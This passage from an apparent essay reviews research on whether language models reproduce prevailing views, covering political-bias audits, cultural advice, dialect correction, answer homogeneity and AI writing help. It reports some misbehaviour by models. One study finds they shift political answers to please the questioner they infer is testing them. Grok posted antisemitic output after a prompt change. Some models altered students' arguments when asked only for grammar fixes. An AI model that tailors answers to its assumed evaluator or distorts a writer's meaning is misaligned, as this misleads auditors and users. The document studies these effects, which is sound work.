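*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other countries with 2,556 questions from two international surveys. It tested one Anthropic model, whose default answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. In the surveys, 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy. The model gave that answer a probability of 1.35 percent, so on this question it barely represented the view of a large minority even in a country whose people it generally resembled.

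Translating the questions into Russian did not bring the model's answers closer to those of Russians. Asking the model how a Russian would respond brought them closer on average, but it also produced stereotypes. When asked this way whether sex between unmarried adults is acceptable, the model assigned a probability of 74 percent to "morally unacceptable", although only about 31 percent of Russians give that answer.

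The two studies differ on the effect of preference training. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of training and found no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. The tuned AI21 model in OpinionQA also stayed close to that company's untuned models. The shift towards educated liberals in OpenAI's models therefore probably came from whom the company employed and what it asked them to reward, rather than from the method itself.

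### Political leanings of recent models

More recent studies mostly find a left-of-centre default on political questions. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had eight models play roles in 20 political scenarios and scored the results from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged about −8, but its results varied so much between scenarios that this was not statistically different from zero. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models with real parliamentary votes and found that their positions were left-leaning or centrist and that they were biased against right-wing conservative parties.

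However, the result depends heavily on what researchers ask. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models the Smartvote questionnaire, which Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views, and compared the answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing ones. Barmettler then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 national referenda and asked for a yes or no. The eight models in this comparison had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party on the questionnaire, but on the referenda they agreed with the Centre party 22 points more. The switch from a four-point scale to yes or no explains some of the drop in agreement, but not the change in which party came first.

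A referendum result also shows what most voters wanted, so comparing a model's answers with it directly tests the second sense of dominance. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave answers that matched the result in 47 of the 48 votes, while Grok's matched in 60 percent. GPT-5.4's score may partly reflect memorized results, because the votes go back to March 2021 and many of the results were probably in its training data.

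Grok and a model from the French company Mistral answered no to 94 and 83 percent of the proposals respectively, rejecting progressive and conservative ones at similar rates. Barmettler reads this as aversion to change. The pattern bears more directly than any left-right score on the worry that models favour the status quo, but the other models did not show it.

### Whether the answers measure views

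People who answer a poll usually already have an opinion, but a language model may not, and its answers to political questionnaires can change with the wording. Röttger and colleagues, whom Barmettler cites, compared a model's position on one popular political test to a spinning arrow.

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) reports 30,990 answers from six leading models to three standard political questionnaires, with changes only to what the questioner said about themselves. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70 to 77 percent of the 500 most partisan poll questions. When the questioner began "As a conservative Republican", that share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. When the questioner claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to between 85 and 93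 percent.

Törnberg and Schimmel attribute the asymmetry to the models' assumptions about who runs such tests. When asked to describe the likely questioner, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 percent of their replies. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, they picked the one that Democrats favour 75 percent of the time. On this account, part of the left-leaning default is sycophancy towards an assumed academic. They also note that the models with the most left-leaning defaults moved furthest to the right for a Republican. But models that start further left have further to move, so this would happen whenever the models end up in roughly the same place. Six models are also a small sample.

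Models' political answers still show some stability. Barmettler cites a study by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained over 90 percent of the variation in scores on a political test, and the phrasing of the question less than 2 percent. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) shuffled the answer options so that a model that habitually picked the first one, for example, would land at the centre of the political chart. Larger models still landed in the left-libertarian quarter. The paper describes this as a tendency among models that handle the questions reliably, not as proof that every model has a stable ideology.

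Whether a model has views matters little for premise 1, because a reader can adopt a statement that nobody believes. The instability matters more, because it means that users do not all receive the same views. Someone who never mentions politics will probably get the default views. A self-described Republican will get answers closer to those that Republicans usually give, possibly in exaggerated form, as happened with the imaginary Russian. Both receive a prevailing view, though each view prevails in a different group. This is awkward for a Republican who is starting to doubt the party's position on immigration and wants to think it through, because mentioning her affiliation makes the model more likely to repeat that position.

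### Advice and dialect

Other experiments look at what models produce when people use them, rather than at their answers to questionnaires. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked three models for advice on ten personal dilemmas, including arranged marriage, an unhappy marriage and an eldest child who wants to move abroad. The requests were written in seven languages, as if by people in ten countries. Two other models rated each of the 840 answers on a scale from 1 (puts the group first) to 5 (puts the individual first). Jeripity Venkata then compared the ratings with answers to the World Values Survey from the same countries.

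On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey would predict. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. It was widest on marriage and women's careers. The advice was slightly more deferential than predicted on only one dilemma, whether to challenge a manager. A woman in Lagos who asks a model whether to keep working after her wedding is therefore likely to hear that her career matters. Many Nigerians would agree, and she may welcome the advice, but it is not the majority view in Nigeria.

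The size of the gap is uncertain because the two rating models' scores correlated only moderately (r = 0.58) and the survey questions only roughly matched the dilemmas. Advice on arranged marriage, for instance, was compared with attitudes to divorce. For Japan the advice was less individualist than the survey, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes in the training data. But Japan also had the most individualist survey score of the ten, so even advice that was the same everywhere would have looked too group-minded there. This simpler explanation would account for part of the difference.

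*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found a result in the same direction using a different kind of test. It placed models on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which arranges societies by how religious and traditional they are and how much they value self-expression. When asked to answer as a "typical person", the models landed among the Catholic countries of Europe, and their answers varied much less than those of real respondents. Catholic Europe is home to a small share of humanity, so these defaults are dominant in terms of wealth and volume of text, not population.

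Dialect provides a test that doesn't involve opinions. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used 17,479 real tweets, each with a translation into standard American English. The researchers gave six openly available models the start of a tweet and compared the probabilities of two continuations. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six gave "I'm going to stay in my room" a higher probability than "Imma stay in my room". Across the whole test, all six gave standard English higher probabilities, even when the tweet began in African American English. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" produced the strongest effect.

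Preference training can add to this. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, the programs that predict raters' judgements, on matching texts in both varieties. The models often scored the African American version lower, and they agreed with human preferences about 4 percentage points less often on it. The handicap therefore appears in the corpus, its filters, the reward model and the finished output.

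Standard English is both the most common variety and the most prestigious, so dialect can't show whether models favor what is common or what is prestigious. College essays come closer to distinguishing the two. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* cites work by Alvero and colleagues in which application essays written by models resembled those of affluent applicants, a minority whose essays admissions officers tend to reward.

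### Preference training as normalisation

In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), Foucault described how schools, armies and hospitals "normalise" people. These institutions compare individuals with one another, derive a standard from the comparison, measure how far each person falls short, and reward those who come closer. Preference training follows nearly the same steps, but it compares answers instead of people and derives the standard from raters' choices.

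Kouros develops this reading in *AI & Society*. On this view, preference training takes judgements of what is "helpful" or "appropriate" from particular people at a particular time and turns them into a standard that applies everywhere, so bias is not a malfunction that better engineering could remove. The result sounds authoritative, although nobody has established its truth by the procedures a court or a science would use. Lakel (2025), in *From LLM to LDM*, makes the related point that models learn genres, ways of framing an argument and positions from which to speak, so researchers should examine whose positions the models reproduce and whose they suppress. A chatbot that declines to give an opinion on marriage may still treat marriage as the normal ending when it writes a love story, and a survey of its opinions would not detect this.

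However, developers sometimes train against prevailing prejudice. Raw web text contains much open racism, and preference training is the main reason commercial chatbots rarely repeat it. The released version of OpenAI's GPT-4 no longer assumed that a couple getting married were Lisa and Mark. Anthropic included principles that encouraged the model in GlobalOpinionQA to consider perspectives from outside the United States, although its answers still resembled American ones. In terms of the 60/40 example, these developers are rewarding the less common answer enough to overcome its disadvantage.

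Kouros could answer that a kinder norm is still a norm, and that a small group of people chose it. That is true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because the same answer would apply to a model that repeated every prejudice in its corpus and to one that repeated none. It also doesn't help us judge which of the two is better for the people concerned. The evidence on dialect supports a narrower criticism. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, in which prejudice against speakers of the dialect persisted in models after training had reduced their open racism. Raters can penalise a slur, but they are much less likely to notice that a model makes slightly worse assumptions about someone who writes "he be working".

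### Views that developers and governments choose

The clearest cases of people choosing which discourse a model reproduces come from those who think the existing defaults are already prejudiced. On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and under it developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers. Its main example of a harmful ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion, in which it includes ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. One of its complaints had a factual basis, since Google's image generator had produced racially diverse Vikings and popes in 2024.

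The order covers the models the government buys, and companies can still sell other models to the public. Vendors can also satisfy part of the neutrality principle by disclosing their instructions and evaluations. But training a separate model for each customer is expensive, so a large buyer's requirements may influence the models everyone else gets. The order also shows why neutrality cannot settle which view a model should reproduce. Whether systemic racism exists is partly a question for social scientists, and a government that classes the concept as ideology has taken a side on how models should discuss it.

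China goes further, requiring providers of public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" under rules in force since August 2023. Some researchers have found that Chinese models favour centralised government more than Western ones do. Barmettler found no difference by country of origin in models' answers to the Swiss questionnaire. But a government can control a model's answers on the few topics it cares about without changing most of its other defaults, and the Chinese authorities have little reason to impose a position on matters the questionnaire covers, such as a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month.

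xAI's changes to Grok show how quickly an owner can alter what users read, and how imprecisely. In early July 2025 the company added a line to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. It told the model not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks on the social network X and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the line and apologised, and later blamed a separate update that had made Grok echo extremist posts by users. The New York Times put a set of political questions to successive versions of the chatbot. By 11 July, it reported, the answers to more than half of them had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

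These episodes count against one part of premise 1, that models reproduce views in a fixed form. Grok's answers shifted within a week, without a new corpus or any change in what most people believed. But its users had no part in the decision to change them, and someone who asked the same question on 1 July and 11 July could have received two different accounts of American politics with no sign that anything had changed.

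## How similar model answers are to one another

A model's answers can resemble one another without matching any view that prevails among people. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, describes how the computer scientist Liwei Jiang asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a 50-word story about a colourful toad. Even with the temperature turned up, the model kept naming the toad Ziggy or Pip and including a hungry hawk and some mushrooms. The stories vary little, but there is no dominant discourse about toads for them to repeat.

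A model's answers can favour the prevailing view and still be varied. If 60 percent of a country's people think that adult children should take in their ageing parents, and a model gives that view in 60 percent of its answers, the answers favour the majority but vary as much as public opinion does. Answers that seem varied can also share an assumption, as when fifty otherwise different love stories all end in a wedding.

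Premise 1 involves both properties, since it says that models reproduce prevailing views in a fixed form. "Fixed" refers to a model's categories rather than its sentences, so the best way to test the premise would be to count ideas. Most researchers have instead measured the overall similarity of texts, which depends on topic, length and style as well as ideas.

It also matters whether the similar answers come from one model or from different models. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two forests that contain the same 50 species of tree. In the first, every plot has all 50 species, and in the second, every plot has a single species, but different plots have different ones. If language models were like the second forest, a person who relied on one model would see very little variety, while a society that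 used many models would still see a lot. The most worrying case is a third forest, where every plot has the same single species.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued that current models come close to this third forest. The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences (Allen School, University of Washington, 2026).

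Jiang and colleagues began with WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT, and kept short, harmless requests in English. They then used a language model to select those that allow many good answers. The resulting dataset, Infinity-Chat, has 26,070 open-ended requests, such as "Name one meaning of life" and "Write a metaphor involving time". Three people judged each of 100 sampled requests, and for 89 of them the majority agreed that the request was open-ended. The researchers put 100 requests from the dataset to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model.

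To compare the answers, they used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They treated each list as an arrow in a space with many dimensions and calculated the cosine of the angle between each pair of arrows. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a cosine near 0 means the texts have little in common. Fifty answers make 1,225 pairs, and the average cosine over those pairs measures how similar a model's answers to that request are.

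In 79 percent of cases, this average was above 0.8. Pairs of answers to different requests typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. For each request, Jiang and colleagues also pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and selected the 50 most alike. These came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if every model had its own distinct way of answering.

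Rewording a request made little difference to the answers. Answers to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.78 between answers to the original wording and answers to a paraphrase. Answers were only slightly more varied for requests that at least one person thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, with an average similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the rest.

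Jiang and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, but some of their results concern preference training. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with reward models' scores. The scores matched the ratings less well among answers that people considered about equally good. A reward model that ranks such answers anyway could teach a language model to prefer one for no good reason. This would add to the effect of the raters' own preference for the familiar. But part of the weaker match is a statistical effect, since any two measures correlate less when one hardly varies.

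### Similar compared with what?

A similarity score shows that answers are narrow only by comparison with something else. Suppose someone asks a model ten times for a metaphor about time and gets eight rivers and two thieves. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and in 29 of them, or 64 percent, both answers use the same image. Whether this counts as narrow depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Pairs with the same image | The model looks |
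|---|---|---|
| Answers to ten unrelated requests | 0% | extremely narrow |
| Ten people, who offer four rivers and six other images | 13% | much narrower than people |
| Ten people, who offer nine rivers and a candle | 80% | more varied than people |
| An older model, which offers ten rivers | 100% | more varied than before |

Every row uses the same model answers. The first baseline makes it much too easy to find repetition, because anyone who sticks to the question will look repetitive next to people answering different questions.

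This is Schaeffer and colleagues' main criticism of the Hivemind study. They re-examined answers from 43 of the original models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them, and looked for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and one about a thief who steals hours. They found these pairs by grouping the embeddings and by having a language model label each answer's main idea. The pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Texts on the same subject, of about the same length and in the same chatty style, therefore score around 0.7 even when their ideas differ.

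Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, the main threshold in the original study. There, 61 percent of pairs passed the threshold, even under a setting meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, and the criticism does not explain this difference. The count of eight models per 50 answers is also hard to interpret. Complete separation would give one model, while a random draw of 50 answers would contain about 22 if the models were indistinguishable, so eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing.

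### One river

In the best-known example from the original paper, Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers from 25 models formed "just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for such metaphors and had a language model record what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers. A weaver appeared in 13.6 percent, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In the answers from the 43 original models, a river appeared in 90.2 percent and weaving in only 3.3 percent.

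So there was one dominant image and many rare ones, not two clusters. This corrects the description but hardly weakens the worry, because one image in nine out of ten answers is less varied than an even split between two. Many of the rare images also came from five of the 15 newer models, which tended to offer several metaphors to choose from. Among the answers that gave a single metaphor, 85 percent used the river. In an October 2026 revision, Jiang and colleagues describe the weaver as a secondary cluster.

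Model answers about time are unusually similar. Schaeffer and colleagues chose 12 topics before collecting any answers, then had a language model sort the answers by their main idea. For time and for change, the most common idea accounted for about 70 percent of the answers. For nature, beauty, food, hope and silence, it accounted for less than 25 percent. How similar a model's answers are therefore depends heavily on the subject, and nobody has measured this for the subjects that matter most to self-formation, such as work, marriage and faith.

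Narrowness and dominance are easy to confuse, as the river metaphor also shows. People have compared time to a river at least since Heraclitus, so a model that keeps doing so may have lost the variety in its training data, or it may have faithfully copied a human habit. Telling which is true would require human answers to the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from paid online workers, but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

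### Asking for something else

The two teams also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, a method that discards very unlikely tokens so that the temperature can be raised without producing nonsense. Most answers stayed similar, and they concluded that developers needed to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method is little evidence about others, especially since the human ratings collected by the inventors of min-p do not show that it increases variety.

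They instead tested five new wordings of the request. In one, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they asked it to consider which metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach. All five wordings increased the spread of the embeddings on most topics and measures. With the poet wording, one measure of how many independent directions the answers spread in rose from 13.8 to 44.8.

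Ideas changed less than the embeddings did. Under the two wordings above, the most common idea fell from 48 percent of the answers that could be classified to about 35 percent. The effective number of different ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4, which could be chance. The share of answers that the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled. Those answers might have been more original or just more muddled. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test the quality of the answers.

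This result, like the earlier example of asking for five jokes with a probability for each, suggests that the narrowness is more a default than a fixed limit. Companies could add such instructions to the system prompt so that users would not have to think of them. That would suit someone who wants ideas for a poem better than someone who needs a clear letter to the landlord, and it would leave the company to decide when people need variety.

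### People as the baseline

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, supplied the human comparison that the earlier studies lacked. They used OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and selected 390 open-ended requests in 13 languages, most of which three or more people had answered. They then collected 50 answers to each request from each of 23 openly available models. The average similarities were:

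| Pairs of answers to the same request | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model, asked again | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, and its gap of 0.093 is about half the gap between one model and people. Davey and colleagues defend comparing one model with many people, arguing that most people hear from many others but consult the same model repeatedly. That is a reasonable argument about what users encounter, though one person asked the same question 50 times would also repeat herself. Answers from different models are much less similar (0.750) than answers from the same model (0.857), so switching to another model recovers some of the missing variety.

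A single model's answers were more similar to one another than people's answers were in all 13 languages. This held with three embedding models and with a measure that only compares short strings of characters. The models' answers were about four times as long as people's, but when Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, the difference in similarity barely changed on the two measures they used for this check.

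Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in 12 of the languages. The exception was Basque, where people's answers were more alike. Some of the smallest models produced incoherent text outside English, and such text varies widely, so this exception may not mean that speakers of smaller languages avoid uniform answers. Davey and colleagues found that the gap between models and people tended to be wider where a model translated better into the language, even after they removed the cases where models often answered in the wrong language. If that pattern holds, better support for a language may bring more uniform answers in it. The study did not manipulate the models' skill, so the pattern does not show that skill causes uniformity.

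This study largely meets the demand for a proper baseline, but it has limitations. It has only about three human answers per request, so it gives only a rough idea of how much people vary. It included no proprietary models such as ChatGPT or Claude. Its main measure is still the similarity of whole texts, so the models' shared style of polite openings and tidy explanations could account for part of the gap even where their ideas differ.

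### Counting claims about the world

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, avoid much of this problem by counting the claims in the answers. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, such as democracy, nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall, using 200 differently worded requests for each topic. A language model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims. Other software then grouped two claims together if each implied the other, so that "the Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Wall came down" would count as one claim.

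The number of groups alone would be misleading, because a model might make one claim constantly and a hundred others once each. Wright and colleagues therefore use a measure from ecology called Hill-Shannon diversity:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i, and the result, D, is an effective number of claims. Four claims at 25 percent each give D = 4, while one claim at 85 percent and three at 5 percent give only about 1.8. Schaeffer and colleagues apply the same formula to metaphors and get 1.86 for the answers that committed to a single image of time. Wright and colleagues also cut most of their samples down to the same estimated completeness, because a more varied source needs a larger sample before its rare claims appear, so equal-sized samples would understate its variety.

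By this measure, diversity has generally risen since late 2022. Newer versions made a wider range of claims than older ones in every model family except Qwen, with the largest gains in Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Anyone who uses older models as a baseline will therefore conclude that diversity is improving.

A web search still gave more varied results than any system in the study. Wright and colleagues searched Google for the name of each topic and took up to 40 of the top pages. These pages scored 3,110 on average, against 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. They consider this a weak baseline, since a person could easily search in more than one way. The gap of about 19 percent is also a minimum, because the sample of web pages was less complete than the samples from the models. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so later ones may have narrowed or closed the gap.

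Models made more varied claims when they could consult search results. Their variety score averaged about 940 when they answered from memory, and retrieved web pages added roughly 660. Small models were more varied than large ones of the same generation, possibly because large models memorise more and repeat the same well-known facts. A user who pays for the largest model may therefore get better but less varied answers.

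The measure counts false claims the same as true ones, so more claims are not always better. Errors and crank theories may account for part of the web's lead and part of the models' progress. The comparison also does not match what one person reads, since few people read 40 web pages about democracy or ask a chatbot about it in 200 ways. Someone who searches still sees several sources side by side, which makes it easier to notice that they disagree.

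Wright and colleagues also compared what models said about events and public figures from eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The models' claims covered the English articles significantly better for five of the countries and the local-language articles significantly better for none. All the requests were in English, so the result may not apply to requests in other languages. But it shows that a model could make a growing number of distinct claims about a country while describing it mainly as English-language writers do.

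### What premise 1 can claim about narrowness

The rise in distinct claims is compatible with the similarity scores because the two kinds of study measure different things. Wright and colleagues varied the wording 200 times and pooled the answers, whereas the Hivemind study repeated one request and compared the answers with one another. A newer model may produce more claims about democracy across many conversations and still give almost the same reply to everyone who types the same sentence. Schaeffer and colleagues compared each of their newer models' own answers to a single request and found an average similarity of 0.805, about the same as in the original study.

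The evidence therefore supports two claims for Premise 1: a model's default answers to a given open-ended request are more alike than different people's answers, and different models overlap enough that switching between them restores only part of the variety. It does not show that models contain just one or two ideas, or that each generation is narrower than the last. The word "fixed" is too strong, because models can also give less common answers and often do when the request changes. Similarity alone also does not show that models converge on prevailing views. Showing that requires comparisons with polls, votes and dialects.

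The teenager who asks what a good working life looks like will probably ask only once, so the overlap between models may matter more for him than the repetition within one. Hearing what different people had told his friends would show him that there are several ways to answer the question. If he and his friends all ask chatbots, even different ones, their answers will probably differ less, and he may take the agreement as a sign that the question is settled.

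## What writing with a model does to people's expression

Premise 2 is that users adopt the views that models reproduce. People can express a view in writing without believing it, for example by sending a letter in words they wouldn't choose themselves and don't quite mean. Help with writing can change a text's style, content or meaning.

Suppose a bus driver types "I'm knackered and the new rota isn't safe" and asks a chatbot to improve it before he sends it to his manager. If the chatbot replies with "I am exhausted, and the new rota is unsafe", it has changed only his style. A version that leaves out his exhaustion and mentions the passengers changes the content (the topics, details and examples a writer includes). "The new rota presents both challenges and opportunities" changes his meaning, because he no longer claims that anything is unsafe.

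### Suggestions that appear as people type

Autocomplete is a mild kind of help, because the writer starts the text and can ignore the suggestions. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) tested whether it still changes how people write. The participants were 60 people who had always lived in India and 58 who had always lived in the United States. Each wrote four short texts in English, one each on a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o in grey, which they could accept by pressing tab.

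The 65 people in this group accepted only 12 percent of the suggestions. But they saw so many that the accepted suggestions made up about 53 percent of the average text by an Indian participant and 42 percent of the average text by an American.

Suggestions made the texts more alike, both within each country and between the two. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Suggestions moved Indians' writing toward that of unassisted Americans by 0.22 standard deviations and Americans' writing toward that of unassisted Indians by 0.12, a small difference. The statistical tests make the results look more certain than they are, because they treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent when only 118 people wrote them.

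A program that guessed each author's country gives clearer evidence. It was right 90.6 percent of the time for texts written without suggestions and 83.5 percent for texts written with them. For the leave requests, which give writers little reason to mention dishes or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9 percent to 60 percent, close to the 55 percent it would have scored by always guessing "India". The suggestions therefore removed most of the difference the program could detect in how Indians and Americans write to a boss.

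The content changed too. One Indian participant without suggestions described Diwali as four days of sweets and firecrackers, with worship of the goddess Laxmi and of cows. Another, who had suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but otherwise wrote about family gatherings, gifts, and "happiness and warmth". A description of biryani written without suggestions mentioned the Malabar style, nutmeg, raita and lemon pickle, while one written with suggestions mentioned "rich flavors and spices". These examples don't show how common the change was, because the researchers picked them.

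Suggestions had less influence on which food or festival people chose. The software always suggested pizza or sushi first for food and Christmas first for festivals. Three of the 36 Indians with suggestions picked sushi, compared with none of the 24 without. Five of the 36 picked Christmas, almost the same share as the three of 24 who picked it without suggestions. Most people wrote about a festival of their own, but some described it in terms that would fit almost any festival.

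### Polishing a finished draft

Writing can become more uniform even when a person finishes a draft first and asks a model only to tidy it. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three models rewrite 1,000 stories from Reddit and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before the release of ChatGPT. They report that the variance in the texts' complexity fell by 21 to 50 percent, which means that a typical text ended up 11 to 29 percent closer to the average. When Meta's Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, however, they became more varied.

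Rewriting also hid some of the clues that a text gives about its author. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict traits such as age and political affiliation from texts by people whose traits were known, then applied the programs to rewritten versions. The score for political affiliation fell from 0.66 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect and guessing would have scored 0.49. The score for age fell from 0.35 to 0.26, barely above the 0.24 for guessing. The programs more often attributed the rewritten texts to men, older people and Democrats, even when a Republican had written the original.

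The programs had learned only from unassisted writing, so we cannot tell how much information about the writers the rewriting removed. A program trained on rewritten texts might have found clues that these programs missed. Some writers would also be glad to lose such clues. For example, a 60-year-old applying for a job may not want her sentences to give away her age.

Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting preserved the core meaning, since 87 percent of the similarity scores between originals and rewritten versions were above 0.95. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. They gave the same drafts and comments to three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The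 students made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction.

This happened even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and removed the "perhaps". The edited sentence still concludes that America is not ready, but its reason now supports the opposite conclusion. In a related test, the models were told to make only minimal edits, but they cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent, removing many uses of "I" and "we" from the essays.

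Both teams can be right, because embeddings reflect a text's subject much more strongly than its conclusion. An email that calls the rota safe and one that calls it unsafe share almost every word and would probably get a high similarity score, so a score above 0.95 cannot rule out a reversed claim. But the shifts that Abdulhai and colleagues measured mix style with meaning, and their evidence for changed conclusions consists largely of examples. The models had also received the experts' comments, some of which probably called for changes to the argument. The comments cannot explain all the shifts, though, since the emotional tone of the essays changed even more when the models worked without them.

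Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o mini, and 27 of these had it write much of the essay. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9 percent higher among these heavy users than among the 45 people who worked alone. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in 100 people working alone took no side, about 51 in 100 heavy users would.

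The study randomised access to the model but not how much people used it. Someone with no firm opinion about money may be more likely both to let the model write the essay and to end up neutral. The 28 people who had access but generated little or no text with the model wrote essays that resembled those of people working alone. A fair test would compare all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't, and would probably show a smaller difference.

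Professionals may be no more careful than other people when they write with a model. Abdulhai and colleagues compared two reviews of each of about 9,000 papers submitted to an AI conference, one that detection software attributed to a person and one that it attributed to a model. The conference had forbidden reviewers to generate reviews with AI. The reviews attributed to a model gave slightly higher scores (4.43 against 4.13 on average) and were more than twice as likely to discuss whether other researchers could reproduce the work. Those attributed to a person were 58 percent more likely to complain that a paper was unclear. If a model writes a review, it may therefore also determine which criticisms the review contains.

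### Better stories that resemble one another

Much of the debate about creative work goes back to an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Everyone wrote their own sentences, so the experiment comes close to isolating a model's influence on content.

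Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had had help. They rated stories from the five-idea group 8.1 percent higher for novelty and 9 percent higher for usefulness than stories by people who worked alone. Usefulness included whether a publisher might develop the story into a book. The gains went mainly to people who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand. When these people had five ideas, their stories were rated up to 26.6 percent higher for writing quality and caught up with those of the most creative writers, whom the ideas hardly helped.

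Stories by people who could get ideas from GPT-4 were also more alike. Their similarity to other stories in their group was higher by about a tenth of the range found among unassisted stories. Access to five ideas instead of one made little difference. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the model but readers get a narrower range of stories if everyone uses it.

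Later studies mostly support the collective half of this finding. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) pooled 61 results from 19 studies of people who did creative work with or without AI. A conference paper on the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average increase in similarity at 0.334 standard deviations. At that size, a random similarity score from the AI group would be higher than one from the group without AI about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if AI had no effect.

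The effect was strongest when people had to solve a specific problem. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) gives the example of improving public transport, and contrasts it with open-ended tasks such as listing unusual uses for a paperclip. This is mildly reassuring about self-formation, because questions about how to live are more like the open-ended tasks. But *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that in most such experiments the person stays responsible for the text and the AI only makes suggestions. When someone asks for a whole story, the model writes it, and models' stories vary much less than people's.

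For a writer who wants to entertain a teenager, better stories are probably worth a small loss of variety. But the readers' ratings don't measure whether the writers gained anything lasting, and the writers who had access to the model's ideas rated their own stories no higher than the other writers rated theirs. The loss also affects people other than the writer. A reader who comes across fifty stories meets fewer kinds of life, even if she enjoys each story more, and stories are one of the places where people find alternatives to the life they know.

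### Help for novices and second-language writers

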